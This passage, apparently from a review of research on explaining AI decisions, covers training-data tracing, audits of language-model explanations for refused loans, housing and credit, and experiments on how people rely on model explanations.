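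These models were small, and influence functions may work differently on large ones, but the earlier results that Sindlinger and colleagues cite are not much more encouraging. For models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, keyword search found supporting text more reliably than an influence method did.

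### Matching an answer with the training text

Text matching avoids this estimation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) of the OLMo models' training data, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full.

The system builds a sorted index of the training text in advance, with an entry for every position in the text. Starting from any word in the answer, it can then find the longest matching passage with a single lookup. It keeps the matches that are long and made of uncommon words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole question and answer. The process takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. If an answer states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains the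 same words, and often the web page it came from.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer, or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from many other documents that word it differently, or taken the words from the prompt. The phrase "payments exceed 40% of income" probably occurs on many web pages, but in Ms Novak's case the 40% came from the lender's policy. A training document can also be wrong, in which case a match means only that the answer and the document share an error.

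The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a score for ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

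### What a deployer can find out

These methods mainly address the first two of the five questions about Ms Novak's refusal: what the answer is based on and why the model gave it. The table shows where each method helps.

| Method | What it requires | Cost in the studies above | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A score from the model for each altered case | About 440 calls per loan | Why the model gave the answer |
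| Removing sentences | The probability of a given statement | 32 runs in a typical example | What the answer is based on, and why |
| Checking citations | The cited documents | One judgement per statement and source | Whether the sources support the answer |
| Influence functions | The parameters and training data | At least one pass over the training data, for the better versions | What the answer is based on, among training texts |
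| Text matching | The complete training data | About 4.5 seconds per answer, after indexing | Where the same wording occurs |

None of these tracing methods establishes whether the refusal follows the lender's rule, though a supporting citation can lead an officer to the right paragraph of the policy. They also don't measure the model's confidence. Shapley values and sentence removal start from a score or probability and explain what raised or lowered it. Both alter the input, so the runs may reveal a change that would reverse the decision, but the lender should still test that change by itself.

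All the removal methods need more runs on long files. A lender could reduce the number by removing whole documents first, then testing sentences only in the documents whose removal changed the answer. For a file of ten documents with 30 sentences each, that might take 40 deletions instead of 300. Removing one document at a time would miss any fact that appears in two documents, so the lender would have to remove both copies together.

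A lender using a closed model cannot compute influence functions, which require the model's parameters, and usually cannot use text matching, because most companies keep their training data secret. The lender can still test how removing sentences affects a one-word verdict by running each shortened file 20 times and counting the refusals. With 32 versions of the file, that takes 640 runs. This method fails for a sentence of prose, because the model will hardly ever write it twice in the same words.

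The lender could check whether bias affected Ms Novak without access to the training data. If it suspects that the model is biased against caterers, rerunning her file with another occupation would show whether that bias had affected her, though not where the model had learned it.

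## Audits of explanations for refused loans, benefits and other requests

Most of the tests so far compare a model's explanation with the model's own behaviour, which nobody can observe completely. Some organisations let other software make the decision and use a language model only to explain it. An auditor can then compare the explanation with the software that made the decision and count the errors.

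The language model has one of three roles. It may explain the result when ordinary software applies a written rule, such as a savings limit. It may put into words the reasons for a risk score that a statistical model computes. Or it may make the decision itself, as it did in Ms Novak's case.

An auditor can check an explanation exactly only when a written rule decides the case. A program can apply the rule to every possible combination of facts to find every reason for a refusal and every change that would reverse it. An auditor can also rerun a scoring model on changed facts, but a score has no definitive list of reasons. Auditors usually compare the explanation with Shapley values, which measure each fact's contribution to the score but depend partly on the background cases the software uses. When a language model decides, the auditor has neither a rule nor a table of contributions to compare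 the explanation with, and has to edit the file and rerun the model.

### A correct reason that does not help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model from Google, received the rules, the application and the decision, and explained that the family was refused because its assets exceeded the limit. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

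The usual tests would pass this explanation, since it names a rule that really led to the refusal. Arunkumar calls the property it lacks recourse validity. An explanation $e$ is recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision:

$$\mathrm{RV}(e)=1 \iff D(y)=\text{allow for some case } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in } \Delta.$$

Here $D$ is the rule, $x$ is the applicant's case, and $\Delta$ is the set of facts the explanation cites, excluding those that define the request. For example, a student who wants a Pell grant does not get recourse by asking for a different kind of aid.

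In this framework, a reason is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever the other facts are. The family's refusal has two reasons, the assets and the home. Arunkumar shows that an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason.

The housing case can serve as an informal proof. Suppose an explanation cites only the family's assets. Changing them cannot reverse the refusal, because the family would still own its home, and that alone is enough for a refusal. The same argument applies to any explanation that leaves out a reason.

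If the explanation cites both the assets and the home, which are the only two reasons for the refusal, then some change to these two facts must reverse it. Otherwise, the remaining facts, such as the family's income and history, would be enough for a refusal by themselves, and so would contain a third reason. In this case, the family would have to both bring its assets under the limit and no longer own the home.

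A single reason for a refusal is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. A set of access rules modelled on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, meets this condition. When a refusal has several reasons, they all involve the user's role in the project, so changing that role can remove them all at once.

Ms Novak could also receive correct but useless advice. If her lender had a second rule against lending to anyone with a recent late payment, she could cut her monthly payments by €90 and still be refused. A recourse-valid explanation also would not reveal the mistake about her income.

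### Seven rule systems and twenty models

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into small programs with five to ten facts each. Three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US. The other four control what users and software may do on computer systems. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons were cases where no single correct reason was enough. Arunkumar counted every possible combination of facts once, so these figures do not measure how often real applicants face the problem.

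The test used 420 refusals, 60 from each system, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty models received the request, the decision and the rules, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences for an audit log. Large and frontier models were tested only on the refusals with several reasons. Each model answered every prompt five times, and variations on the prompt brought the total to 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation, and a program then checked whether any change to those facts would reverse the refusal. The automated verdicts matched Arunkumar's hand labels on 95% of a set of 200 explanations.

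Five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse in 92% to 99% of the refusals that had several reasons. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97%, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. Models of similar size also differed widely, with Gemma-4-31B at 97% and Qwen3-32B at 54%. When four open models reasoned at length before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%.

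All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew. The table shows the average share of explanations that gave recourse.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models reasoning at length | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

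The last row covers only 34 refusals, so its figures are less certain, but the decline is steady. With four or more reasons, an applicant had to change 4.5 facts on average. Arunkumar ran the frontier models with little reasoning, then reran three of them on these hardest cases with more reasoning. All three had scored 76% with little reasoning. With more, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose to 93% and GPT-6 Luna to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only to 78%.

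### Why checking the reasons is not enough

Checking whether the stated reasons are correct, which is probably how an organisation would audit its refusal letters, failed to identify bad advice when a refusal had several reasons. Arunkumar measured whether each explanation stated a reason that the rules had actually produced. This measure separated useful from useless explanations with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, and two related measures of correctness scored 0.48. For refusals with a single reason, the same check scored 0.93 on the small open models, because recourse then requires only stating that reason.

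Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% would still have left the applicant refused. The number of facts an explanation cited was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75.

Arunkumar also had three language models judge a sample of 2,800 explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. A deployer can therefore use a language model to check its letters if the question is about the outcome, but the deployer should first test that model on cases where a program has computed the answer.

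### Ways to improve the advice

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to name every rule that causes the refusal. Adding this one-sentence instruction raised the rate of giving recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points in every open model that had given it less than 90% of the time. Gemma-3-12B improved most, from 23% to 84%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five points. With the instruction, the small open models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and more of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. An applicant might change something that did not matter, though this seems a smaller harm than missing a reason.

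Asking directly for advice did not help. When Arunkumar told three small models to explain exactly what the person would need to change, their results moved by −6 to +2 points. Addressing the explanation to the applicant helped most of the small models, but mainly because this prompt also removed the four-sentence limit.

The same three models did best when a program listed every reason in the prompt and the model only had to explain them. They then gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. This requires a program that applies the organisation's rules, which an organisation that automates its decisions already has. Leaving the rules out of the prompt lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

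Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal. An explanation that cites both the family's assets and its home, but advises the family only to reduce its assets, could pass even if that change alone would not work. In a stricter test, Arunkumar made the specific changes that explanations proposed and applied the rules again. When the three small models were required to propose a change, 81% to 86% of their explanations contained a usable one, but the advice worked in only 17% to 21%. Among 13 models that addressed the applicant, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of explanations, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid. Part of this gap may come from explanations that gave reasons without proposing a specific change.

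Sometimes no advice can help a refused applicant. In 86% of the public-housing refusals with several reasons, facts that Arunkumar treats as unchangeable, such as a lifetime duty to register as a sex offender, were enough on their own for a refusal. This figure, too, counts combinations of facts, not applicants. An honest explanation would state that reapplying is pointless, but Arunkumar did not test whether models' explanations do this.

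The rules in the study are also simpler than real ones. The food assistance program covers only one-person households, and each fact has only a few possible values, so an agency cannot expect the same percentages on its own cases. The argument about missed reasons still holds for any rule under which several facts can each cause a refusal.

This is difficult for lenders that follow Regulation B, the US rule on reasons for refused credit. Its official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But an applicant who fixed all four problems listed in a correct letter would still be refused if a fifth, unrelated fact were enough for a refusal. If space is short, the lender could at least state that other reasons exist.

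### Putting a credit score into words

When a statistical model scores an applicant, software can pass each fact's contribution to a language model, which turns the figures into a letter.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested explanations using data from 400 real people. A scoring model had turned them down for credit, a promotion or law school, or had assigned them to remedial classes, though the consequences were hypothetical. Five language models each received a person's details and the three facts with the largest Shapley values, and wrote an explanation. A sixth model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the original table. In a manual check of 100 extractions, 94 were fully correct.

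| Model | Correct values | Correct direction of effect | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Whether a fact helped or hurt the application probably matters most to an applicant, and the two small models got this wrong for about a quarter of the facts. In 86% of these errors, a model presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, from the 1970s, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these facts correctly, apparently because it relied on the usual meaning of such words instead of the numbers in the prompt.

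Models also invented problems when the three most important facts all favoured the student, as they did in a third of the student cases. Mistral Large and Ministral presented strengths as weaknesses, and students who had never failed a class could read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". The exercise probably encouraged this by assigning remedial classes at a predicted risk of failure of only 10%. A student with mostly good signs could still exceed that threshold, and the model had to explain why.

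*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) gives a similar example. An applicant earning $92,000 a year asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest effect on that estimate. The language model did not mention it and instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate. The language model, Phi-2, is small and old, and one case is not enough to estimate an error rate. But the researchers had already taken the usual precautions, such as giving the model only the most important facts and turning off random sampling, so the example shows that instructions in the prompt do not guarantee a correct letter.

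They recommend three automatic checks before a letter goes out. The letter should mention only facts that were supplied, give the right direction for each effect, and include the most important fact. If a letter fails, the lender can send a standard text instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that tries to repair the text. One component extracts each fact's value, direction and rank from the explanation and compares them with the original table. Another writes feedback for a new version.

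OCBC, a bank in Singapore, already uses such explanations to look for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A statistical model scores customers on 280 features, and the analysts who review each alert get a language model's explanation of the ten features that contributed most to the score. Evaluators rated explanations from three language models on 20 alerts, and the average scores for factual accuracy were 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 out of 5. Common errors included exaggerating a feature's contribution, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios between money coming in and money going out.

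The bank chose the most accurate of the three, gpt-oss-120b. In live use, 89% of the new system's alerts were real cases, compared with 61% under the old rules. That improvement is good evidence that the scoring model works, but not that the explanations are accurate. Analysts reported that the explanations made their work easier, but some explanations could still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues rely on prompt instructions and periodic human review to limit errors. Software could check every alert for tenfold exaggerations by comparing the figure in the explanation with the original number.

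### Guessing the reasons behind a score

Instead of calculating why a scoring model gave a certain result, a lender could ask a language model to explain it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* compared this approach with giving the language model the answer. When GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the 24 facts in order of importance and had to repeat the list, they made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". This task only tested copying, so it does not show that the models would describe the effects correctly in prose.

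Without the list, the models had to choose the four most important facts from the applicant's details and the predicted risk. Someone picking four of the 24 at random would get

$$\frac{4}{24}\approx 17\%$$

of them right on average. The models got between 6% and 23%. Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the simpler of two scoring models, with 6% and 7%, which suggests that they followed general ideas about credit that did not fit it. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the results to between 18% and 52%. Even the best of these would leave about half of the stated reasons wrong, and a lender that has the scoring model can calculate the contributions anyway.

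### Why the reference for a score is uncertain

An auditor can check exactly whether an explanation matches the table of contributions that the language model received. It is harder to establish whether the table gives the right reasons. Pratama and Tseng calculated contributions with Shapley values and with LIME, which approximates the scoring model around one case with a simpler formula. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important facts overall, but only weakly on their order. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while Shapley values ranked it eleventh. A letter that stated the main reason correctly according to one method could therefore be wrong according to the other.

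An accurate table can also hide an input's influence from the applicant. In the data, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 inputs because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. An applicant with a past default might read that a poor grade had raised the risk and never learn that the default had lowered the grade.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows that explanations can differ between models that predict about equally well. Li invented a formula for a credit score, generated 10,000 examples and trained several models on them. In the true formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments (25 against 24). The Shapley values for one neural network reversed that order (22.6 against 25.4). These values may still describe each model correctly, but a lender should not present its model's reasons as facts about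 why people fail to repay.

When the language model itself makes the decision, an auditor has to estimate even the table of contributions, as AlMarri and colleagues did for financial cases. A lender with a written policy can avoid this problem by having ordinary software apply the policy.

### Explanations for different groups

Two people can get the same decision but explanations of different quality. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested for such differences with 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario stated the decision, and each of five models justified it for two people who differed only in a demographic signal, usually the name. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and how cautious the wording was.

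Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight measures, but this result is much weaker than it sounds. For each pair, the study used the absolute difference

$$\Delta_m=|m(e_A)-m(e_B)|,$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the number of words, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the two explanations. This number is positive whenever the explanations differ at all. If women got ten more words than men in half of the pairs and ten fewer in the other half, the average absolute difference would be ten words, although neither group had an advantage. The statistical test asked only whether the differences were greater than zero. To show that demographics mattered, the study would have needed a baseline, such as the difference between explanations for two people from the same group.

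The signed differences are more informative, but small and mixed. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Explanations for racial minorities were two words shorter than those for white people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but this comparison covers only eight scenarios. Four of the study's 25 signed comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

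Veldanda also told two models to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in style, so Veldanda suggests that these differences may come from training. They may also be ordinary variation between any two answers, which no instruction about fairness would remove. The study did not check whether the stated reasons were correct, because the scenarios had no rule or score to compare them with.

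Van den Bulck and colleagues had such a reference, and they tested directly for differences between groups. They gave the models a person's sex, age, race or health, withheld it, or changed it, keeping everything else the same. Although the scoring models never used these characteristics, the explanations differed in two ways.

Some groups received more false explanations because their files contained more of the facts that a model misread. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini treated it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this level of experience, so the model correctly identified whether the most important fact helped or hurt the person for 37% of women and 70% of men. The error came from the work history, not the gender label. In a similar comparison by age, describing younger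 employees as older did not improve their explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy, mainly because they made few errors.

Other differences came from the race label itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that gender and race played no part in the decision in 38% of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so these statements left less room for the rest. The explanations for non-white applicants included about 15% of the less important facts in their files when the model was given their race, and 28% when it was not. Each file had only three such facts, so the loss was less than half a fact per explanation.

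GPT-4o mini made a more harmful mistake with students in poor health. When given information about students' health, it mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for those in poor health but in only 2% for the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, even though the prompt stated that the scoring model did not use health.

Withholding these characteristics removed most of the differences caused by the label, but not the errors about work experience. A lender that wants to assure applicants that race played no part could print the same assurance at the bottom of every letter, so that who receives it does not depend on the language model.

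## Experiments on people who receive explanations

An explanation can pass every audit and still not help its reader. Ms Novak's loan officer needs to notice that the model's recommendation to refuse her loan is wrong, while still accepting its good recommendations. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers show people a model's answers with and without explanations and record their decisions.

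### Measuring reliance

In the most informative design, each participant decides twice, first alone and then after seeing the model's advice. Suppose that loan officers reassess 100 old applications for which the lender knows the correct result. In 20 of them, the officer is wrong at first and the model is right, and the officer switches to the model's answer in 15. In another 10, the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the right answer in 4. Two rates summarise this:

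$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{15}{20}=75\%,\qquad \text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{4}{10}=40\%.$$

Ideally, both would be 100%. The officers gain 15 correct decisions and lose 6, so their accuracy rises by nine points. A lender that looked only at accuracy would not learn that its officers usually gave up a correct judgment when the model wrongly contradicted it.

Many experiments ask for only one decision, after participants have seen the advice. Researchers then report how often people accept right advice, $r$, and wrong advice, $w$. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right in a share $a$ of cases, people's accuracy is

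$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w).$$

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept any answer raises both $r$ and $w$, so whether it helps depends on how good the model is.

People's ratings of how much they trust an answer are easy to collect, but may have little to do with whether the answer deserves trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well a model had justified its answers. Answers with an explanation averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer. A lender that surveyed its loan officers might therefore find that they liked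 the explanations, but still not know whether the officers caught more errors.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

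| Theta's answer came with | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Wrong answers did so well partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When Theta was right, an explanation cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%, so some participants may have stopped inquiring too early.

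Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, participants who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The difference may have arisen because more careful people were more likely to click. The links also led to real, mostly accurate pages, making them more reliable than the citations in commercial products covered by the audits described earlier.

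Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Still, an explanation that gives the relevant numbers together gives readers a chance to notice a mistake.

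The best format also depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants were most accurate when they saw sources alone (52.6%) and slightly less accurate with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the rates in the table also held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the formula above would give 69% for sources alone and 74% for both. Accepting every answer from such a model would give 90%. The 69% and 74% are only illustrative, because participants would probably trust a more accurate model more than they trusted Theta.

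Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought at least some of its explanations were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. Tests often find that models' stated reasons are unfaithful, so people with less technical knowledge may be the most likely to misunderstand what they can learn from an explanation.

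### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problem themselves. They gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of each participant's problems wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

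The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
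| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. As each participant saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it is

$$\frac{54.2}{60.4+54.2}\approx 47.3\%$$

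for the group that saw only answers.

Showing users arguments for and against the model's answer produced the lowest false trust and tied with showing the full reasoning for the highest accuracy. Users weigh the two sides much as an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses listed in a peer review. A lender could ask its model to argue against its own recommendation, and the output might include the objection that the policy averages income over two years. But the model could just as easily miss that objection and produce a weaker one.

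Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with giving no explanation. Their figures do not support this, because false trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. They suggest that participants who saw no explanation knew too little to judge the answer alone, which is plausible. The one-sided argument did make people accept wrong answers slightly more often (58.0% against 54.2%), but it had a much larger effect on right answers. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged.

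The groups were also too small to rank the formats with confidence. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between seeing only the answer and seeing arguments for and against it is about one standard error. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. The ranking also changed with participants' knowledge. When participants thought they might solve a problem given more time, arguments for and against worked best, with 64.0% accuracy. When they had no idea how to solve a problem, the full reasoning did slightly better than arguments for and against on accuracy (58.9% against 56.7%) and false trust.

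Participants' opinions were again a poor measure of how useful the explanations were. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They gave the same rating to only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

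### When explanations helped people find errors

Explanations had much better results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, 80 science and engineering students each answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Twenty students saw only its answers and got 48.5% right. Another twenty also saw its explanations and got 72.5% right, better than the model's own 60%.

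The explanations helped students accept the model's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for students who saw only answers. When the model was wrong, students who saw explanations found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other group.

The other two groups did much worse. The group that saw explanations written by experts was 55.5% accurate, and the group that saw the model's probability for each option was 47.0% accurate. The probabilities may have been useless because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

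The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had twenty people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one is probably a mistake. But a gain of 24 points is hard to attribute to chance, and it clearly conflicts with the gain of about five points from one-sided explanations in the exam study.

The tasks probably account for much of this difference. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A physics explanation may rely on a formula the reader has never learned. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help mainly when they let people verify an answer, which would apply far more to the LSAT questions than to the physics ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people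 defer more to automated advice when it is harder to check.

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues had a similar result. They asked 100 students to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with the AI's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. Students with written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. Spatial patterns described in words may be hard to check, but an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote these explanations, so they may just have been worse.

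In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer to such a puzzle and then the explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The experiments also differed in their participants and tasks. The law-test participants were university students with technical training, while the exam participants had only finished high school. The law-test participants had to choose an answer themselves, which may have made them work through the question. The exam participants only had to accept or reject the model's answer.

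Differences in model accuracy explain little of the gap. The model was right half the time in the exam study and 60% of the time in the law-test study. If the exam participants had used a model that was right 60% of the time, and had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, their accuracy would have been about 61% with one-sided arguments and 55% without. The gain would have grown from about five points to about seven, still far below 24.

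Ms Novak's file involves both kinds of task. An officer can check an explanation of her debt ratio against her bank statements and the policy, much as a reader can check an LSAT argument. Given an explanation of why her catering business is unlikely to grow, the officer would be closer to the position of the high-school graduates.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested counterfactual simulatability by asking 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a changed question, whereas participants in the experiments above judged whether an answer was right. The volunteers first saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and the changed question. They made a prediction, read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again.

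After people read the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions on the 700 changed questions. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, as the experiment had no group that looked again without an explanation.

The benefit of explanations varied with the kind of change. They raised accuracy from 76% to 82% when the researchers had added facts to the question. When the researchers had reversed one of its assumptions, explanations raised accuracy from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. On two of the three sets of changed questions that language models had written without such a scheme, explanations made no difference or reduced accuracy slightly.

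Participants' comments help explain why. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. One participant read that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to correctly predict the answer to a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction.

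Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help users understand a model overstates the results for their human participants. Language models gained far more on the same test, with an average improvement of about 15 percentage points for a strong model and about 31 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Researchers who use a language model in place of a human reader may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps.

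### Showing the evidence

People may need less from an explanation if they can check the answer against its evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

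Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other kind of information. They reported using the explanation in 51.8% and their own knowledge in 20.3%. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. By contrast, most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a link. Much of the difference is probably due to placing the text beside the answer, so that nobody had to leave the page to read it.

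Some participants relied on explanations instead of reading every document. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. However, the type of explanation had no significant effect on whether people followed the model. Overall, participants followed 73.4% of its right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. They followed wrong verdicts least often when they read explanations of uncertainty (32.1%) and most often when they read explanations of the verdict (39.5%). The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

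Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the model's output successfully. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how well people would have done without them. Asking for more research also had no downside for participants, whereas it would take up a loan officer's time when other files are waiting.

People who trusted the system more accepted more of its verdicts (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and acceptance within each group. These are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation and may actually be correlations between trust and use of the evidence.

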